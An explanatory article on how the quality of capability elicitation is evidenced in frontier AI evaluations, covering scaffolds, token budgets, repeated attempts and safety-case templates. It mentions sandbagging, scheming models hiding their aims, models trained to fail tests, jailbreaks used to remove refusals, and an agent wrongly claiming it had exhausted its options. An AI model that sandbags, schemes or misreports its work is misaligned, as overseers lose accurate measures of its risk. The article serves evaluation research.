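# How the quality of capability elicitation is evidenced in evaluations of frontier AI models

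## What is capability elicitation, and why must its quality be shown?

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show what it can do. A model that fails a task when given only a bare question may pass it when given clear instructions, suitable software tools and room to work, so a test score reflects the tester's effort as well as the model's ability. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union define elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training in order to measure them "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective".

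Elicitation quality matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and for abilities that could do severe harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. If a developer reports that a model cannot do such a thing, the weight of that finding depends heavily on how hard anyone tried to make the model succeed. Underelicitation occurs when measured performance falls below what the model could reach with the effort relevant to the risk. The size of that shortfall is called the elicitation gap, and it can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

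### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model is approaching, or has passed, a level of ability that would make severe harm possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that evaluators usually have to rely on proxy tasks. For example, testers cannot let an amateur build a bioweapon to see whether the model helps, but they can check whether it helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

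The tests come in several formats. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes question sets that a second model grades against experts' marking schemes, exercises in which the model acts as an agent on a computer, and "red teaming", in which specialists probe the model by hand. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who have only a tool such as a search engine. Its automated tests take a few days, and its most intensive work can take several weeks.

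Agent exercises have the most components. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, which is a standard security exercise, the agent must find a secret string (the flag) on a target computer system. The evaluator writes the instructions and chooses which version of the model to test. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator places it inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and lets it act in steps. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it on the target machine and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command.

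This loop continues until the agent submits a flag or exhausts its budget, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In its example protocol, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, recommends a computing budget of at least twice what the human labour for the task would cost. After the run, a script compares the submitted string with the real flag. The software also saves a transcript of every model output, tool call and result. The same agent with the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the evaluator repeats the run and averages the results.

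METR's protocol combines many such results into one number, the agent's "horizon" in hours. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, each higher level covers tasks four times longer than the level below, and level 6 reaches 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get a total, L. The horizon is then H = 4^L / 60. One of METR's illustrative agents succeeds on all level 0 tasks, on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks in levels 1 to 4, and on none above that, which gives a total of about 3.3 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

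METR proposed in 2024, as a very conservative threshold, that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action. If a broken tool had made METR's illustrative agent fail every task longer than an hour, its total would have dropped to 2.74 and its horizon to about 45 minutes. A fault in the test would then have put the same model below the threshold.

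### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' safety frameworks rest largely on "if-then commitments". For example, if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with creating and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. In the version of OpenAI's framework that the report summarises, a model at the "High" level requires safeguards and security controls, and further development halts at the "Critical" level until specified protections are in place.

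Someone still has to decide which test results count as reaching the threshold. The AI Security Institute said it was still working towards settling this in advance for every threshold. The decision is also open to pressure. METR warned that developers who revise their evaluations after a model crosses a threshold may face strong incentives to build new ones that produce the result they want.

A score below the threshold lets a developer make an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. This can be part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. Developers were relying mainly on inability arguments when *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) appeared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers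 announced during 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. When a developer still claims that a model is below a threshold, the claim depends on the testing. One obvious reason it might fail despite its evidence is that the testers did not try hard enough. Safety-case writers call a stated reason of this kind a defeater.

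### The methods

Trying harder can mean quite different things, and the capture-the-flag exercise can illustrate all of them.

Prompting changes what the model reads. For example, the evaluator might tell the agent to survey the target machine and write a plan before attacking. A prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a poor result from an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore understate what some of them can do, even though it looks fair.

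Tools extend what the model can act on. An agent with a Python interpreter can write a short program to break a cipher that it would otherwise have to work through by reasoning alone.

Scaffolds organise a model's work on a task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it loses access to the early steps. A scaffold can keep a file of the passwords an agent has already tried, for example, so that the agent doesn't try them again. More elaborate scaffolds have several copies of a model criticise one another's proposals.

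Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If an agent finds the flag in 10% of independent attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The 65% figure is relevant if an attacker can retry freely and knows at once whether an attempt worked, as an intruder trying passwords might, but the 10% figure is relevant if the attacker has only one chance or can't tell a working recipe from a useless one.

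More computation at run time gives the model longer to think. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. An evaluator can raise the "reasoning effort" setting or the token budget, for example by letting an agent run for ten million tokens instead of a default one million. Performance generally improves with effort, though how much depends on the field.

Evaluators remove refusals because safety training teaches models to decline harmful requests, and an agent that declines to attack the server scores zero whatever its skill. They usually do this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Evaluators without access to one can try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards.

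Fine-tuning is additional training on a narrower body of material, such as worked solutions to other capture-the-flag exercises. It changes the model more than any other elicitation method, which makes it hard to tell whether the model already had a skill or learned it from the extra training. This distinction may not matter much for risk assessment. If thieves could steal the model, or the developer plans to release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an attacker could do the same training.

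This tuning can also inflate a score. If evaluators adjust prompts and scaffolds on the same tasks they use for the final score, the agent may do well on those tasks and little else. Evaluators therefore tune on a development set and measure the final score on a separate test set.

How much elicitation is enough depends on which attacker the evaluator is modelling. For an inexperienced criminal, the AI Security Institute suggests using prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. For a well-resourced group, it calls for more specialised elicitation. OpenAI, in its framework as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aims for the high end of what attackers could be expected to manage, including fine-tuning if the weights will be public. METR's more practical rule of thumb is that elicitation falls short if another team could quickly and predictably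 improve the score on the test tasks.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent ten attempts at a capture-the-flag exercise. The instructions describe a small network and, in the last paragraph, name the one machine the agent may attack. A bug in the scaffold cuts off that paragraph. The agent probes the wrong machine in all ten attempts and scores zero.

Suppose an agent fails to find a flag in ten runs out of ten because a bug cut off part of its instructions. By ordinary statistics, this puts its true success rate below about 26% with 95% confidence, but only when the instructions are cut off. More runs would measure that rate more precisely without showing how well the model does with full instructions. An engineer then reads a transcript, fixes the bug and repeats the test, and the same model finds the flag four times in ten. This kind of bug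 is familiar, and METR (2024) lists truncated task instructions as an example of a spurious failure, which is a failed run caused by something easily fixed, such as a bug or a refusal, rather than by a limit of the model's ability.

Any one of the four successes, if valid, would have been enough to show that the ability exists. Evaluators have to check successes too, because an agent that finds a solution file left in the test environment by mistake has shown nothing about its hacking ability. A valid success shows that the model can do that task, whereas a failure has many possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, the prompt may be poor, a tool may be broken, or the budget may be too small. The model may also be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

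A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test is better at eliciting that ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and suppose a model without the ability never passes. If the test would bring out the ability in a capable model nine times in ten, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If the test would bring it out only three times in ten, the same failure leaves the probability at about 41%.

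Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling whether anyone has elicited its capabilities optimally. For misuse by people, they argue, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do, which is possible in principle if evaluators have fine-tuning access or refusal-free models that attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations at the time fell short even of this, and the advantage largely disappears once attackers have the weights. For a model acting on its own, they argue that what human testers can elicit does not indicate the limit of what it can do.

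OpenAI accepts part of the point, as its framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The disagreement is over how strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks a capability when evaluators have made a serious effort to elicit it, and the score doesn't show how much effort they made.

### Where evidence of the effort comes from

Documentation is the most common kind of evidence. Developers describe their testing in the "system cards" they publish with new models, and outside evaluators do so in their own reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the elicitation procedure among the things that every evaluation report should record. However, elicitation can be poor even when it is fully described. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, could check whether researchers had described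 their prompting strategy, but not whether the strategy was good.

Transcripts come from whoever ran the test, whether the developer or an outsider, and let readers check why particular runs failed. Government bodies such as the AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as METR provide outside review. They may test the model themselves or carry out a methodology review, in which they assess the developer's testing without rerunning it. Developers and evaluators can also show that their own process followed guidelines written by METR, the AI Security Institute and the international network. METR cautions in its *autonomy evals guide* that evaluators who follow its advice may still underestimate a model if they misclassify some of its failures.

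## How much can better elicitation change a result?

Better elicitation can raise the same model's score from middling to nearly perfect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness (also called a scaffold) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both results in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score takes account of how many actions the player needs compared with people. The two harnesses differed in what Astra could remember between actions. With the Standard harness, it kept only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also used compaction, which replaces the older part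 of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, with these scores and costs (rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
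| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The headline figures compare the best result under each harness, at different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the gap is still 35.9 points. The harness also mattered more than the effort setting. With reasoning effort at "none", Astra's score in the Provider Adapter was 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort setting, so lower spending doesn't explain the Standard harness's low scores.

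OpenAI had run into the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read the model's attempts and found two faults in the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it tested the two changes on games that anyone can play. ARC Prize's later results, for a different model on games outside the public set, make the diagnosis more credible.

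ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with the minimal interface. An inability argument needs a test closer to the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI uses these features in its own products and a criminal could use them too.

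Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the Provider Adapter, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, obtained with the Standard harness. Some of the apparent progress between the models came from this difference in how they were tested.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

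A much larger budget can also reveal new abilities, though not always many. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

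The team then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent configurations, and the total rose to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The results for individual conjectures show what the single $300 attempt missed:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
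| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run resolved the two conjectures that Astra resolved every time. Resolving the other three took more than $300 and, apparently, some luck. Astra did disprove one of these three, conjecture 1, during the benchmark run, at a cost of $405. Its prices were not yet public, so the harness charged its tokens at an older model's lower prices and let attempts run past the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and disallowed the disproof. They also note that the agent was shown the wrong remaining budget and might have paced itself differently with the right one.

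Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the extra attempts don't count as a benchmark score. Budgets, configurations and numbers of attempts all varied, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. There were also 172 failed attempts to set against the three extra successes. The team made them on 56 of the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved, trying each of the 56 between two and five times.

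The most direct evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from cyber tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the gap was equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. More recent work measures the effect of letting an agent work for longer.

Until recently, better elicitation often made little difference. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that many older models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger token budget mostly just made runs more expensive. AISI and Irregular, which also runs cyber evaluations, found that this had changed for models released from November 2025. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks could be solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Older models gained less from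 the extra tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost only around $10, which a criminal could easily afford. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of larger token budgets in terms of time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On narrow cyber tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. This model would have been below a one-hour threshold at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one. For the most capable models, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

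Longer tasks need more tokens, which explains much of this. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a high time horizon depends on those tasks. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model that AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

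The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. AISI has also said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates on its narrow tasks become too high for it to calculate time horizons. It has kept the limit for some measurements so that it can calculate horizons and compare models, while acknowledging that the limit understates what models can do. ARC Prize accepts a similar trade-off with its Standard harness.

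### Where extra effort changed little

Not every improvement in the setup raises the score. METR usually measures time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, and some readers suspected that commercial coding agents would do much better. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tested this directly. For Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, a bare version of the usual agent loop. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them.

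Neither commercial product had a statistically significant advantage. METR repeated the comparison on many random redraws of the data (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also worried that Claude Code might have run short of tokens, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

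This null result deserves some weight because METR looked for faults in the new setups. It read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the usual scaffold, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces and line breaks, and rescored them. But METR's adaptations of the two products, which people normally use interactively, were still rough. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. METR also thought that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might do better. It doubted that the time horizon would more than double, but even a doubling would matter for a model close to a threshold.

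In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the usual published token budgets with much larger ones. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same scaffold throughout, and found large gains in some cases and negligible gains in others. The gains below are averages across the models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
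|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and its gain has a spread of ±11 points. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger produced almost no gain.

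Whether extra computation "adds little" on the two software benchmarks depends on the starting budget, and their usual budgets were already large. AISI's summary of its research starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks by 10 million tokens.

More elaborate tools do not always improve results. For the Erdős conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent persistent memory, the ability to delegate to other agents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Neither the more elaborate agent nor the library had improved accuracy over a basic agent on another benchmark of open conjectures, but Adamczewski and Bloom included both in case future models could make better use of them.

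### How to read a curve of performance against effort

A single score hides all of this, so AISI recommends plotting performance against the computation the agent may use. McFadyen and colleagues draw such a curve from complete runs. For each run i, they record its final score s_i and the number of tokens κ_i at which it first reached that score. The run counts as zero at any budget below κ_i and as s_i from there on. Averaging over all N runs gives the height of the curve at budget t:

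S(t) = (1/N) × Σ s_i × [κ_i ≤ t]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. This assumes that a model works the same way with a small budget as with a large one, which may be wrong if the model can see how much of its budget is left.

The next thing to check is the slope at the right-hand end. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget, the cap, with the score at half that budget:

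g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The measure g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, at the current pace. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench looked small only because the budget had grown by little more than a third. At that pace, a tenfold increase would add about nine points.

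A score on a curve that is still rising is a lower bound on the model's capability, but a plateau is harder to interpret. On "The Last Ones", both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

The evaluator's rules can also produce a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. On HealthBench, when models received no feedback on their answers, every run ended this way before using up its budget. The curve is flat out to 10 million tokens because the models had stopped producing new answers under these instructions, so it doesn't show what 10 million tokens of useful work would achieve.

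Sometimes a model gives up too early, and better instructions can change that. In a 2026 case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would get a smaller model to write poems a hidden judge would rate highly. It could request a limited number of the judge's ratings, but when the limit was high, it left most of them unused. Telling it to work harder achieved little. In 13 of 15 runs it still claimed to have exhausted its options, and these runs had more than half of their ratings left on average. Requiring it to use 95% of the ratings was no better, because it wasted them on prompts it had already tested.

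Two other changes roughly doubled the score at every budget. The experimenters told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible and gave it some general advice on searching. Each time the agent tried to finish, they also handed the work to a fresh copy of the model, with a summary and the results so far. A curve drawn from the original agent would have flattened well below what the same model could do. However, the task is narrow, and the hint about near-perfect scores was true, whereas an evaluator testing for a dangerous ability may not know whether success is possible.

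Even when scores really plateau under one method, another method may still raise them. On HealthBench, for example, McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten independent attempts instead of giving it all to one. On a pass/fail version of the score, the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 50% to 78%, though someone would still have to recognise the good answer among the ten. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse when the budget was split, because each attempt needed more depth. Neither experiment tested retraining, which OpenAI tried when it deliberately fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss model for misuse.

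MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues more generally that returns to extra tokens diminish and that performance eventually plateaus. Diminishing returns fit AISI's cyber results, in which each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, so each further point took more tokens than the last. The claim about plateaus is harder to apply to a particular model, because MIRI's trend line averages the ten highest-scoring models in each range of token use, and those models can differ from one range to the next.

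### What happens when another team tries again

A later attempt by another team can expose a gap that the first team missed, as OpenAI's retest of GPT-5.6 Sol did. Such checks are most informative when the model stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Someone was therefore able to solve some of the conjectures on which Astra had failed. But the 17 include solutions from outside Epoch AI, regardless of the model or budget used, so they can't be used to calculate how far Epoch AI had underelicited Astra.

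Another case suggests that asking the right question can matter as much as the scaffold. A post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* claims that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of Astra's results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, models people were already using had an ability nobody had noticed. The claim is second-hand, though, and the later attempts had an advantage because whoever set the problem already knew that it had a solution and which answer was correct.

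## What must be shown about elicitation to argue that a model lacks a capability?

An inability argument has to get from a score on a test to a conclusion about harm in the world, and this takes several steps. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through the steps for cyberattacks and produced a template that developers could fill in with their own results. Stripped of detail, the example that runs through the template goes like this:

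1. One of the easiest serious attacks would be for a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, to use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. If the model could raise this person to the level of a more skilled attacker, it would score above a set mark on two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them.
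3. The model scored below the mark on both suites.
4. The testers drew out as much of the model's ability as this risk requires.
5. So the model can't give this person that much help, and it is unlikely to be a serious concern in more difficult attacks.

A developer would have to defend each premise. It might have overlooked an easier attack, especially since governments keep some attack methods secret. It also has to set the right threshold score, ideally by measuring how people of different skill levels perform on the same exercises using only internet search. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model is bad at. No set of exercises covers entirely new kinds of attack. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline, which is little use once the weights are public.

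Goemans and colleagues draw the overall argument as a tree, using the Claims Arguments Evidence notation. A claim (C) is a statement about the world. An argument (A) breaks a claim into smaller ones or replaces it with one that is easier to check. Evidence (E) supports the claims at the bottom of the tree, and defeaters (D) challenge that support. The number in each label gives the level in the tree, and an "x" marks a side-claim, an assumption that must hold for the step to work.

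One of these side-claims in the tree concerns elicitation. At level 7, the developer replaces a claim about what the model can do with a claim about what it scored. This replacement is legitimate only if there was no underelicitation, which is claim C7.x.

### The elicitation branch

The template splits C7.x into two claims. C8.1 is the claim that there was no "prosaic" underelicitation, the ordinary kind that happens when testers don't do enough. C8.2 is the claim that there was no sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues also include a side-claim, C8.x, that these two cover every important source of underelicitation, but they assume this without giving evidence.

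Someone who checks only for lazy testers or a deceptive model might miss another cause of poor test results. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* mentions in a footnote that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests. In that case the model wouldn't be scheming, and an outside tester might have worked hard. One could still call this prosaic underelicitation if an attacker could undo the training.

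Three pieces of evidence support the branch. The most important, E8.1, is a record of the elicitation work. Whatever level of effort the risk calls for, Goemans and colleagues want the developer to document its process and give the report to independent reviewers, along with transcripts of individual runs. The other two, which they regard as more indirect, are adherence to outside guidelines such as METR's and governance audits, which examine how a company manages quality. One example is an audit against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

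This ranking isn't argued for at length, but it makes sense. A reviewer with the transcripts can see whether the agent received its full instructions in a particular test. Even if an auditor confirms that the company has a procedure for checking instructions, a bug may still have cut them off in that test.

Even with a complete record, a reviewer mostly sees what the testers tried and can't see the better ideas that never occurred to them. E8.2 helps with this because it involves tracking what other people get out of similar models, through public leaderboards for AI agents, code repositories, research papers and developer forums. If outsiders are getting much better results with a technique that the evaluator didn't use, the evaluator has more work to do.

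The corresponding defeater, D8.1, is that people keep improvements secret. OpenAI had good reason to publicise the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle score, but a criminal group that found an equally effective setting for breaking into networks would have good reason to hide it. Public leaderboards therefore give better evidence about techniques that help with ordinary work than about those that mainly help with crime, though many help with both.

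E8.3 is evidence from supervised fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model on successful demonstrations of the task. If the model still fails after this training, a poor prompt is a less likely explanation. Goemans and colleagues also count such a failure as evidence against sandbagging, unless the model has suddenly become capable enough to resist the training (D8.3).

The strength of E8.3 depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Goemans and colleagues raise two problems with them under D8.2. First, an attacker may have better demonstrations than the evaluator. For example, a state could train the model on its own unpublished database of software vulnerabilities. Second, the demonstrations may not suit the model, which might succeed by a different method.

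*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* illustrates that second problem. Suppose a model can solve hard physics problems either by deriving exact answers or by writing a simulation, and is much better at simulations. Fine-tuning it only on exact derivations makes it less likely to try a simulation, which lowers its score. Yet a report that mentions this fine-tuning would look more thorough than one that doesn't mention any.

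Goemans and colleagues address both secret improvements and better training data by setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that even if an attacker gets somewhat stronger results, they still fall short of the dangerous level. This is reasonable, but the threshold then has to allow for everything the testers don't know, and the template gives no way to work out how large that allowance should be.

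### Other versions of the premises

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, rely much more heavily on fine-tuning. In their version, the model must fail the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it to do them, and the developer must show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities. They prefer training on human demonstrations to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful behaviour when the model happens to produce it, so a model that never finds a solution may learn nothing, and its failure is weaker evidence of inability.

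Requiring proof that fine-tuning works makes the argument stricter than the template's, perhaps too strict to satisfy today. Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers don't understand the assumptions well. Training can fail because there are too few examples, the examples are too similar, or the optimisation goes wrong.

They also include a premise that the template handles less directly, which is that the model will remain incapable for as long as it is deployed. The model may learn from its users, and people will certainly build better scaffolds for it. A developer can watch for these improvements and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but only if the weights are secure. For a model with public weights, the claim has to be a forecast of what anyone will be able to elicit over the following years.

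Clymer and colleagues' last premise is that the red team must be "sufficiently competitive" with the people and AI systems that might cause harm. This is close to the template's C8.1, since both compare the testers with an adversary. They don't expect the testers to find the best possible scaffold and don't think the argument needs it.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* lists four assumptions behind any inability argument. It assumes that the developer has identified every relevant capability, that the tests cover them all, that the tests are realistic enough to predict behaviour in deployment, and that elicitation has brought performance close to the model's ceiling. If elicitation falls short of the ceiling, the developer must know how to extrapolate to it, for example from how much new techniques have helped in the past.

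*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* requires evidence of the most a model can do because it is concerned with a model that secretly pursues its own aims. In misuse cases, a human attacker's budget could set a lower standard, but scheming involves no such attacker. This makes Barnett and Thiergart's objection, that tests never establish an upper bound, much harder to answer for scheming than for misuse. The paper concedes that sufficient elicitation is difficult to achieve or verify, partly because the best techniques change so quickly that any fixed set of rules would go out of date.

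A few inability claims need no elicitation. For example, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was built to handle only text, so it cannot process audio. Arguments from a model's design get weaker as models become more autonomous, because an agent that lacks a tool may be able to find or build one.

### When can the testers stop?

For misuse, the standard could be either to match the attacker the testers are worried about or to use the best methods known to anyone, which Goemans and colleagues call state-of-the-art elicitation. Goemans and colleagues define prosaic underelicitation as effort below what the attacker could foreseeably manage. State-of-the-art elicitation is the most demanding case and applies to the most sophisticated attackers. It normally involves fine-tuning, tools and agent scaffolds as well as careful prompting.

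They describe the process as repeated rounds of improvement on a development set and take their conditions for stopping from METR. Testers should no longer be seeing spurious failures, and further work should be yielding diminishing returns. Ideally, testers should also know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement.

The condition about spurious failures is the easiest to check, because someone can read the transcripts and look for broken tools or refusals. It also applies to every kind of attacker, since a failure caused by a bug in the evaluator's scaffold is not evidence that a novice using a working commercial product would fail.

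Diminishing returns are harder to interpret, because they may reflect the testers' methods as much as the model's limits. A team that has spent a week rewording its prompt may gain almost nothing on the last day, even though a change of scaffold would have doubled the score. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the computation budget among separate attempts on HealthBench helped after scores had flattened.

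The condition about known approaches partly answers this, since it requires testers to look beyond their current method. But "known" has to mean known to people in the field. If it meant known to the testers, a badly informed team could satisfy the condition more easily than a well-informed one.

### A novice and a state

The two standards are easier to compare with real budgets attached. The appendix to the template describes the attackers as follows:

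| Attacker | Budget per operation | Time | AI resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | up to $1,000 | several weeks | commercial models, basic AI tools |
| Moderately resourced state | up to $1 million to $10 million | several months | proprietary information, specialised scaffolds |
| Well-resourced state | up to $10 million to $1 billion | years | custom systems, fine-tuning on private data |

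Matching the novice can take many runs, though Goemans and colleagues think that limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. At the roughly $10 a run that AISI reported for its largest token budget, the novice's $1,000 buys a hundred runs. If an agent succeeds in 1% of independent runs, the novice has about a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred, while an evaluator who stops after ten runs has about a 90% chance of seeing none. The difference matters less if the novice can't tell which run worked, but a successful break-in is often obvious.

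Novices also benefit from other people's engineering. Someone with no technical skill can subscribe to a coding agent that may be better than a scaffold the evaluator wrote quickly. "Novice-level elicitation" should therefore mean that the user's requests are simple, not that the software is crude.

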